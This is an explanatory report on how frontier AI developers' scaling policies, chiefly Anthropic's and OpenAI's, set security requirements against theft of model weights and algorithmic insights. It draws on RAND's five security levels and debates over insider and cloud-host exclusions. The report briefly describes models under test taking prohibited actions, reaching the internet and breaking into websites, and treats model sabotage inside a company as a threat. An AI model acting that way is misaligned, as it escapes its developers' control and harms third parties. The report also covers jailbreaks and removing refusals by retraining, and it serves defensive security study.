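# Security safeguards under frontier AI developers' responsible scaling policies: what they require of company security teams

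## What is a responsible scaling policy, and why does it depend on security?

A responsible scaling policy states which safeguards an AI developer will apply as its models gain dangerous capabilities. These policies cover catastrophic harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and frontier models, which are at least as capable as the best existing models when they appear. Deployment safeguards stop people from misusing a model through products such as a chat application. Security safeguards protect the model itself, and the systems that train and run it, from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Security teams build and operate the security safeguards. Deployment safeguards depend on this work because filters and monitoring run on the company's own servers, and someone who steals a copy of the model can run it elsewhere without them.

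Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea. METR (2025) counted twelve published policies by March 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published none. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy twice, in October 2024 and February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

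### Model weights

A large language model is a long list of numbers and a description of how to combine them. In training, software runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the numbers a little each time. The final numbers are the model weights. They contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model.

Model weights are expensive to produce. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, but training a model still costs far more than using it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At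 that price, a thousandth of GPT-4's training bill, $78,000, buys more than 15 billion tokens, or some 12 billion words. A thief pays for none of the data, computing power or research behind the weights. Besides hardware to run them on, the thief needs only the architecture (the model's structure before training), and may be able to infer that from the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what surrounds them. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. For these reasons RAND concentrated on the weights, and the early policies mostly did too. The focus has since widened somewhat. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic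 now plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the deployment safeguards that run on the developer's servers. These include classifiers, which are separate models that read what users type and what the main model answers, and systems that detect abusive accounts. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. That training is stored in the weights, so the stolen copy will refuse too, but the thief can train it further on examples of compliance until the refusals disappear.

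Nor can the developer call the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A company can repair a weak filter after release. It has no comparable remedy for a stolen file. (Where a developer publishes the weights itself, as some do, there is nothing left to steal, so the decision to publish has to carry the whole assessment of risk.)

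### The if-then structure

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post introducing the February rewrite, describes the policy's original principle as conditional, or "if-then", commitments. The developer first evaluates a model with question sets, practical tasks and sometimes trials with human participants. It then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability described in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards that the policy requires for that threshold.

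Companies write these commitments down early to put pressure on themselves. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked out the idea with METR in 2023, an early goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared a capability unsafe without certain mitigations, its staff have a reason to finish them in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a strict promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to the accompanying commitment to pause development. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet those recommendations on its own.

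Comparing a model with a threshold has been the hardest step. Anthropic concedes that pre-set capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

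Thresholds for other dangers have the same difficulty. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research, and version 3.4 counts it as met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of progress for which automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees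 no contradiction, since one statement concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The trigger is therefore a judgement that may come before any model has clearly failed a test, so security teams cannot wait for it before starting on controls that take a year to build.

Security can also delay training. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the delay was mainly to gain time to protect the weights better from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also proposed making the if-then rule general, by blocking the training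 or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### One case from test to safeguards

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is the clearest example. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that in internal testing the model did better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons, as reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The relevant threshold was whether a model could substantially increase someone's ability to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

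Anthropic could not say whether Opus 4 had reached it. For the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had been able to conclude that stronger protection was unnecessary. Under its policy, however, the stronger protection also applied where the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far *below* the threshold. So Anthropic activated what it calls the ASL-3 Standard as a precaution, while it went on testing. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level; earlier models had carried the ASL-2 protections.)

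The standard covers deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic installed classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round the safeguards that work consistently enough to extract long chains of instructions. They are not meant to block isolated, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. For security, Anthropic reported more than 100 controls around the model weights, including two-party authorisation for access and a limit on how fast data can leave the environment that holds them. The count is Anthropic's own and is a poor measure of how well the controls work. ASL-3 security is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, whereas ASL-2 security dealt with opportunistic thieves.

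Defences against skilled intruders also help prevent misuse by novices. A novice is unlikely to break into Anthropic's network, but if someone else steals the model's weights and the copy circulates, he can use it without the classifiers that would have stopped him. Under the entry for this threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), developers should therefore argue convincingly that neither using the products nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. To do so, a developer needs both effective filters on its products and strong security for its weights.

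### Theft, tampering and reach

Preventing theft is the most familiar task of security teams under these policies, and the one with the best-developed measure. RAND's scale of five security levels ranks defences by the attackers they can probably withstand, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of leading states. But RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and set aside the integrity of models and the misuse of legitimate interfaces as separate problems. A high level on the scale is therefore not evidence that a model is safe from tampering.

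Tampering requires write access rather than read access. Someone who can change the weights, training data or training code could, for instance, make a model obey a concealed instruction. A cap on outgoing data does not catch this, because nothing has to leave the company's systems, so the defence is to control and record changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), written two months before the first policy, recommended applying existing standards for secure software to models, so that each deployed model has a chain of custody back to the developer. Anthropic's current plans include searching development records for training processes or data that conflict with its published document describing how Claude should behave.

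Security also covers what people and programs already inside the company can reach. For its most demanding threshold, Anthropic recommends internal controls that apply to all employees and contractors, including the chief executive, partly because internal tools are often less restricted than public products. The models are now somewhat like insiders, since they write code and carry out research on company systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment) among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test took actions their developers had not planned or had prohibited, and some of those models reached the internet and broke into websites, as Daily Sabah notes.

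### Some security terms

Few of the methods are specific to AI. Under least privilege, each person or program has only the access a task requires, and only while the task lasts. Under the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 for its ASL-3 safeguards, engineers have no permanent high-level access to the weights. They must request it for a limited time, give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and wait for a colleague to approve. The approval step is two-party authorisation, which Anthropic had earlier compared to a vault that opens only with two people's keys.

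Defence in depth means arranging several barriers so that if one fails, the others can still stop an attack. If three independent barriers each stop nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. Real barriers are seldom independent, since one administrator's account may control all three, so more attempts usually get through. Anthropic's 2024 plans combined approved-software lists on staff computers, separate compartments for different kinds of asset, and decoys, including fake model weights that honest users have no reason to access.

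Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it, whether for money, out of conviction or under pressure. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop this because the person already has access. Companies rely instead on narrow permissions, approval from a second person and colleagues who report concerns. These measures take time, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity.

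Logging means recording who did what on which system. Security staff collect the records in one place so they can search them for suspicious patterns as events unfold and reconstruct an intrusion afterwards. Without logs, a company may be unable to tell whether a theft has taken place.

In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The term covers two different exercises. A security red team tries to break into the network, for example by acting as a disloyal employee or corrupting a supplier's software. A red team for deployment safeguards uses prompts to try to get past the model's filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company completed a goal of this second kind, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it measured against outside participants in its reward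 programme. A good result on that test is evidence about the filters on biological weapons content, but it doesn't show whether an intruder could copy the model's weights.

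## Which attackers must the defences withstand?

A security standard has to specify which attackers it should stop, because whether an intruder could copy a model's weights depends on the intruder's skill and resources. Defences designed to stop an amateur with a downloaded hacking kit do almost nothing against an intelligence service with a thousand specialists.

The first scaling policies often named the attackers that defences must withstand, but without concrete plans for stopping them. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, was meant to fill that gap. It lists ways to steal weights, classifies attackers by their resources and sets out a matching scale of defences. Anthropic's May 2025 policy includes the report in the guidance its security programme should follow where appropriate.

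### Ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are conventional hacking: attackers run their own code on a company machine, take over someone's login, break the system that controls access, or bypass it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth is specific to AI and includes using a model's answers to reconstruct or imitate the model. The other four are wiretaps and stray signals from equipment, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribes, extortion and getting an agent hired.

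Some of these techniques are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180 when RAND wrote. The intruders who breached the password manager LastPass started by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a patch for it more than two years earlier. A military takeover is at the other extreme of the list.

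RAND found a real-world case for most of the attack vectors. For a few advanced vectors, it relied on several experts who said that cases exist but are not public. For some of the AI-specific vectors, it relied on a majority view that they are new but likely. Outsiders cannot check these two parts of the list.

Experts then helped RAND score how feasible each technique is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are rough averages of opinion. They refer to a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection, so the odds for a company under repeated attack are worse. For example, if each operation has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent operations succeeds is 64 per cent.

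Eight of the vectors scored as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company that thinks only about criminals may have no defence against these. Strong defences in one place also do not make up for weak ones elsewhere, because many of the techniques are separate paths to the same file. For example, good software defences do not help if someone can walk in and remove a disk.

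### Five classes of attacker, five Security Levels

RAND classifies attackers by the people, time, money, infrastructure and existing access that a single operation can draw on. Each class can do everything the weaker classes can. A Security Level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Typical measures |
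|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, hardware security keys, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but significant access | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, decoys |
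| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state groups | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware |

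The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has every measure from SL1 and SL2. RAND assigned each measure by looking for the weakest class of attacker that could plausibly use the technique it defends against, then revised the result with its experts. RAND offers the lists as starting points, not as a compliance standard.

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice, applied everywhere. The most important step for AI developers comes at SL2, where the company gathers all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Most later controls need this defined set of systems to apply to. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

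SL3 is the first level that covers insiders and criminal syndicates. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The defences also overlap. A hacker who takes over a researcher's laptop appears in the company's systems as the researcher, so a rule that limits what the researcher can copy also limits the hacker.

At SL4, the company builds critical restrictions into specialised hardware instead of relying on software and general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. One such measure is confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to protect data even while the chip is processing it. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this was important, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The number of independent security layers also rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because RAND assumes that states know of many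 software flaws that nobody else has found.

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level. It is more cautious about SL5, the highest level, where it says only that one "could plausibly" claim this. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts also agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. On the two highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts that number to the low tens, while others called such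 a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND gives reasons to think that the scores understate the threat. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on known cases will be too low. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so another attack costs them much less than one that needs new tools. The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to act against it at home has a considerably harder task.

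### The attackers in scope for ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard under version 2.2 of its policy, which set the aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

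The scope excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example by devising a new chain of attacks or compromising an employee. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks on zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about).

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is close to RAND's SL3. The criminals, terrorists and corporate spies it covers match RAND's third class of attacker almost exactly. It also covers some state programmes, which is less ambitious than it sounds because RAND places even capable hacker groups in its second class when their attacks are untargeted. The two differ on insiders, since RAND's third class includes attackers such as a senior member of the research team, while Anthropic's standard leaves out employees with that kind of access. Comparing these definitions suggests that ASL-3 asks for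 SL3 without protection from the insiders who could do the most damage.

Anthropic chose which attackers ASL-3 must withstand based on the danger that its weapons threshold addresses. That threshold concerns help for people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, because such help could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. A state with its own weapons experts would gain little from it, and Anthropic's policy required further testing to confirm this. Helping a moderately resourced state programme was a separate, higher threshold, for which Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, a stronger standard it had not yet written.

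That reasoning holds as long as the state keeps what it steals. If the copy leaks from the state, or the state gives it to an armed group, the weights reach the people ASL-3 is meant to keep them from. The reasoning is also weaker for the other danger for which version 2.2 required ASL-3 security, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. A state may have no use for novice-level weapons advice, but automated AI researchers could be very useful to it.

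### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

The policy classifies insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker without access therefore counts as basic, while an engineer of modest ability who can request access counts as sophisticated. Anthropic committed to robust controls against basic insiders, and described stronger protection against sophisticated insiders as part of its preparation for higher security levels.

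With the exclusion, Anthropic withdrew its commitment that its controls would be good enough to stop people who request access to the weights, but it did not remove any controls. Two-party authorisation, for example, applies to exactly these people.

The policy leaves some attackers out on the general ground that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That reason fits a foreign intelligence service better than an angry employee, who might have no weapons expertise. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, later gave a reason more specific to insiders in the discussion under Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against, and that the company has its own reasons to keep their number small and to vet them, so a formal commitment adds comparatively little. At this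 level of capability he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers would contain that risk.

Critics objected to Anthropic relaxing the requirement a week before it took effect. Outsiders may reasonably suspect that the company was about to miss the original requirement, though no public evidence shows whether it would have.

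They also doubted that a company can exclude insiders from the standard and still keep out criminals. Organised hackers commonly take over an employee's account and use its permissions. Controls that cannot stop an engineer with access from copying the weights may not stop a criminal gang that has the engineer's credentials, even though the standard covers such gangs. RAND similarly notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. How much the exclusion weakens the standard depends on how many employees have or can request access. A company can closely watch a few dozen people, but if the exclusion covered most of the technical staff, little protection against organised crime would remain.

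### Are the cloud companies attackers too?

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which requires the model's weights to be in those companies' data centres. Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in his post that this puts Anthropic in breach of its policy. He published the post in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia.

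Habryka argues that weights are at most as secure as the company whose computers hold them. Anthropic's list of attackers in scope includes corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all have an interest in a competitor's model. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres that lack the precautions of high-security government facilities. If a senior executive at one of the hosts ordered a theft, the team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing. It would then have almost unlimited physical access to a computer with the weights in memory, and Habryka thinks a competent team could extract them. He points out that Anthropic itself has published a paper on what it would take to protect a model in these conditions, and that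 most of the measures in it are not standard practice.

Habryka's complaint was that a company should follow its published commitments as written. He did not claim that such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies has a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also did not call Anthropic reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic is good for the world.

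Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud. He said that it had made no exceptions and had never said it would, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka accepted that Anthropic would be in compliance if it could withstand a theft backed by a host's executives, but with only Clinton's word for it, he remained sceptical. According to Habryka, Clinton then replied briefly by email that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

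Karnofsky made that second argument publicly, writing that the May update put the scenario out of scope and that this was separate from how secure the cloud partners were. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve of such theft while AI was no more capable than it was then.

Clinton first replied that Anthropic meets the standard in the cloud, while Karnofsky replied that the standard does not cover this attack. Both can be true, but readers learn little from Karnofsky's reply about whether a host could take the weights.

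Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counts as an "insider". Habryka, like the people he had consulted, took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that the definition would cover 50 to 100 people on that reading, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it included the cloud companies' staff. Karnofsky thought it natural to count anyone with authorised access, and cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders who did.

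Habryka answered that the policy's wording is access to "systems that process model weights", which is wider than authorised access to the weights themselves. A data-centre manager can walk up to the machine without permission to read what is on it. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access and did not know why the sentence was worded that way. For Habryka, this restored the original charge. If only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion does not cover most executives and managers at the hosts, and they count as corporate spies.

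Habryka's case also faces a technical objection, which is that large cloud companies design their systems so that their own staff cannot read customers' data. Amazon builds its Nitro servers with no way for an operator to get into them, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and reported no gaps. Physical access to a server therefore does not guarantee access to its memory. Habryka replies that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating hardware protections. Public information does not settle which view is right for the machines that run Claude.

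Version 2.2 supports Habryka more on the meaning of "insider" than on the alleged breach. Its footnote defining insider risk depends on the words "internal employees", which are hard to apply to a manager at Amazon. The policy covers partners in a separate clause, which requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the same criteria in a third party's environment. RAND similarly lists vendors with access to information under supply chain attacks, separately from bribed or planted employees.

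But the clause on third parties also supports Clinton, since it keeps the cloud inside the standard and calls for documentation that the public has not seen. The standard is also high protection against *most* attackers, so a hypothetical theft by one of three hosts, ordered by that host's leadership, does not clearly show that Anthropic falls short. The exchange does show that two people who know the policy well, one of them inside the company, could not agree on whether it covers some of the best-placed attackers. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. He had also come to doubt that a policy should go into so much detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter.

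Confidential computing is the most direct protection against a host that wants to read the weights, but RAND places it at SL4. A company at SL3 that rents its computers therefore has to rely to some extent on the owner's good behaviour.

### Know-how is harder to contain than a file

A thief may also want the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to structure and train a model, improve it after training, and run it efficiently.

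Such knowledge is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that newer ones will overtake. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. This requirement reduces the number of dangerous thieves, although a thief without these resources could sell the method to someone who has them.

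The large size of a weights file helps protect it, but even a valuable insight may fit into a few lines of code or a few spoken sentences. The insight exists in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memory of everyone who worked on it, and many of those people need it to do their jobs. Participants in the study pointed out that the attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through a conversation at a party.

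Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Their evidence is a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up work with 20 experts, so the findings are again informed judgements rather than measurements. Six of the vectors are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out information in conversation, and knowledge former employees take with them. Several techniques, such as exploiting exposed passwords or wrongly configured systems, scored as feasible even for amateurs. The participants considered human intelligence the most serious category. The company's own AI tools are also a concern, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show one team what another is keeping secret.

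The five insight security levels face the same five classes of attacker. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it:

- Level 1 adds only a few measures to those that already protect weights.
- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- Level 3 adds formal compartments with technical access controls, and bans personal devices for AI research.
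- Level 4 separates the compartments by encryption and brings in exit screening and strict rules on international travel.
- Level 5 forbids remote work on the protected insights and lets nobody work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Its measures even include living quarters on site.

Protecting a company's insights requires securing its model weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A company may still choose different security levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

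Compartments hinder research because they separate ideas from different areas, and researchers often make progress by combining such ideas. The experts mostly agreed that the higher levels are expensive and that strong attackers make them necessary, but disagreed on whether the benefit justifies the expense in a given company. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofed or shielded rooms, which most of those from intelligence considered essential. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open which insights deserve protection, since some are more useful to society when published.

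### What level do the developers reach?

There are few public estimates of the levels companies have reached, and they are imprecise. RAND noted in 2024 that many organisations, including some outside AI, already had many of the measures it listed, especially at the lower levels. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower insight levels. Neither report gives a level for a named company.

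The scope of ASL-3 suggests that Anthropic's security for its model weights was somewhere between SL2 and SL3 when it activated the standard, and that it fell short of SL3 mainly in its defences against insiders. This rough estimate assumes that the company's controls work as it says. It could also be too high because a system that is strong against outside hackers may still have one neglected path to the weights.

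Developers also appear to fall short of SL5, the top of the scale. In an essay for the think tank IFP, members of the RAND team call for a national sprint towards SL5, which would make little sense if any developer were already there. They also warn that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND's budgets and head counts describe what attackers could do in 2024. If ten people with $1 million can now do what took a hundred people and $10 million then, defences that reached SL3 in 2024 no longer stop the attackers RAND designed that level to stop.

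## What does each company's policy commit it to on security?

Anthropic and OpenAI both require stronger security as their models become more dangerous, but they define the requirement differently. Anthropic recommends levels from RAND's scale to the whole industry, but measures its own obligations against the protections it already has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security practices for models at its High threshold. At the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI has to stop development until it has decided what security such models need. The framework doesn't specify a RAND level or a class of attacker that OpenAI's security must stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes the company's practices for the purposes of Californian and European law.

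| | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Any frontier model that the Californian or EU rules cover; security does not rise with capability |
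| Stated target | For itself, protections at least as strong as ASL-3; for the industry, roughly SL4 for novel weapons and automated research | High: robust controls against external and internal adversaries; Critical: not yet specified in the text | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical assets, including weights |
| Named controls | Few; mainly the existing ASL-3 controls and the Roadmap's goals | Layered defences, least privilege, multifactor login, 24-hour monitoring, outside audits | Encrypted weights, multi-party approval, rate-limited interfaces, staff screening, sandboxing |
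| When they apply | Continuously, for relevant models | During development at both levels; safeguards against misuse at High only before release | Before and after release, including for unreleased weights |
| If Anthropic or OpenAI falls short | It reports the change or missed goal; it must delay only in certain competitive situations | High: no release; Critical without a standard: no further development | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable; a repair plan for breaches of the EU code |

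### Anthropic's plan and its recommendations

For each threshold, Anthropic's current policy describes a dangerous capability, summarises what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and recommends what every frontier developer should do. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its own planning and public policy work, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

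For models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's plan is similar to the recommendations. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the recommendations continuously. The recommended precautions against theft are meant to stop opportunists and include central control over third-party applications and software updates, and ASL-3 already goes further than these.

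Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ from its plans for itself at the threshold for novel weapons. At this threshold, a model could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the resulting weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure such models "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat early. If ASL-3 lies somewhere between SL2 and SL3, the security Anthropic recommends for the industry is at least one level higher than what it plans for itself.

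Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 at the automated research threshold, where models could do the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its own plan for this threshold lists several projects, including research into unconventional defences and central logging of AI development, but again sets no security level.

SL4 may be too low for this threshold. RAND reserved SL5 for the top priorities of leading states, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious priority. Anthropic's choice is partly explained by its condition that security should stop the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights, so the level depends on who joins as well as on the model. SL4 might be enough if the most capable states joined, but the same reasoning would lead to SL5 if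 they did not.

Under the recommendations, a developer should make "a strong argument" that theft and misuse will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Earlier versions of the policy defined each AI Safety Level by a list of required controls, though Anthropic had already loosened the ASL-3 list in October 2024 to focus on overall outcomes. Anthropic now considers fixed lists too rigid for future models, but acknowledges that two developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would like third parties to judge these arguments. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic itself assesses whether its security team has achieved the intended outcome.

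Even Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 no longer commits it to being highly protected against most attackers. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to meet that standard. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic now commits only to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are today. Because attackers adapt, it only "hopes and expects" that those protections will remain sufficient for the standard. If AI tools make ordinary criminals much more capable, Anthropic could comply with its policy by keeping every control in place, even if those controls stopped fewer criminals.

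Anthropic has also changed its account of why theft matters. When it excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025, it argued in the changelog that weapons advice was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights. It also argued that the danger from a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work was mostly sabotage by the model itself inside the company, which requires no theft. The current recommendation for automated research concerns much more capable models and treats theft by states and abuse by the most privileged employees as central risks.

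### How the Frontier Safety Roadmap works

The Roadmap lists public goals, most with a target date, in security, deployment safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and gives the full text to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Anthropic publishes dates for its security goals mainly in the hope that they will make its own departments cooperate, as the need to have ASL-3 ready did in 2025. Large security projects need work from departments that don't report to the same manager and may have commercial reasons to put it off. Anthropic may change the goals, but the policy says it "will strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Missing a goal would somewhat embarrass Anthropic and require an explanation in its next Risk Report, its regular published assessment of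 its models' risks, but would not stop a release.

The update log shows how this has worked since February 2026. Anthropic met its internal red-teaming goal about ten weeks early. It wrote a report on data retention as planned, then decided not to set a dated follow-up goal because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. It retired its alignment goal in October and is considering what should replace it.

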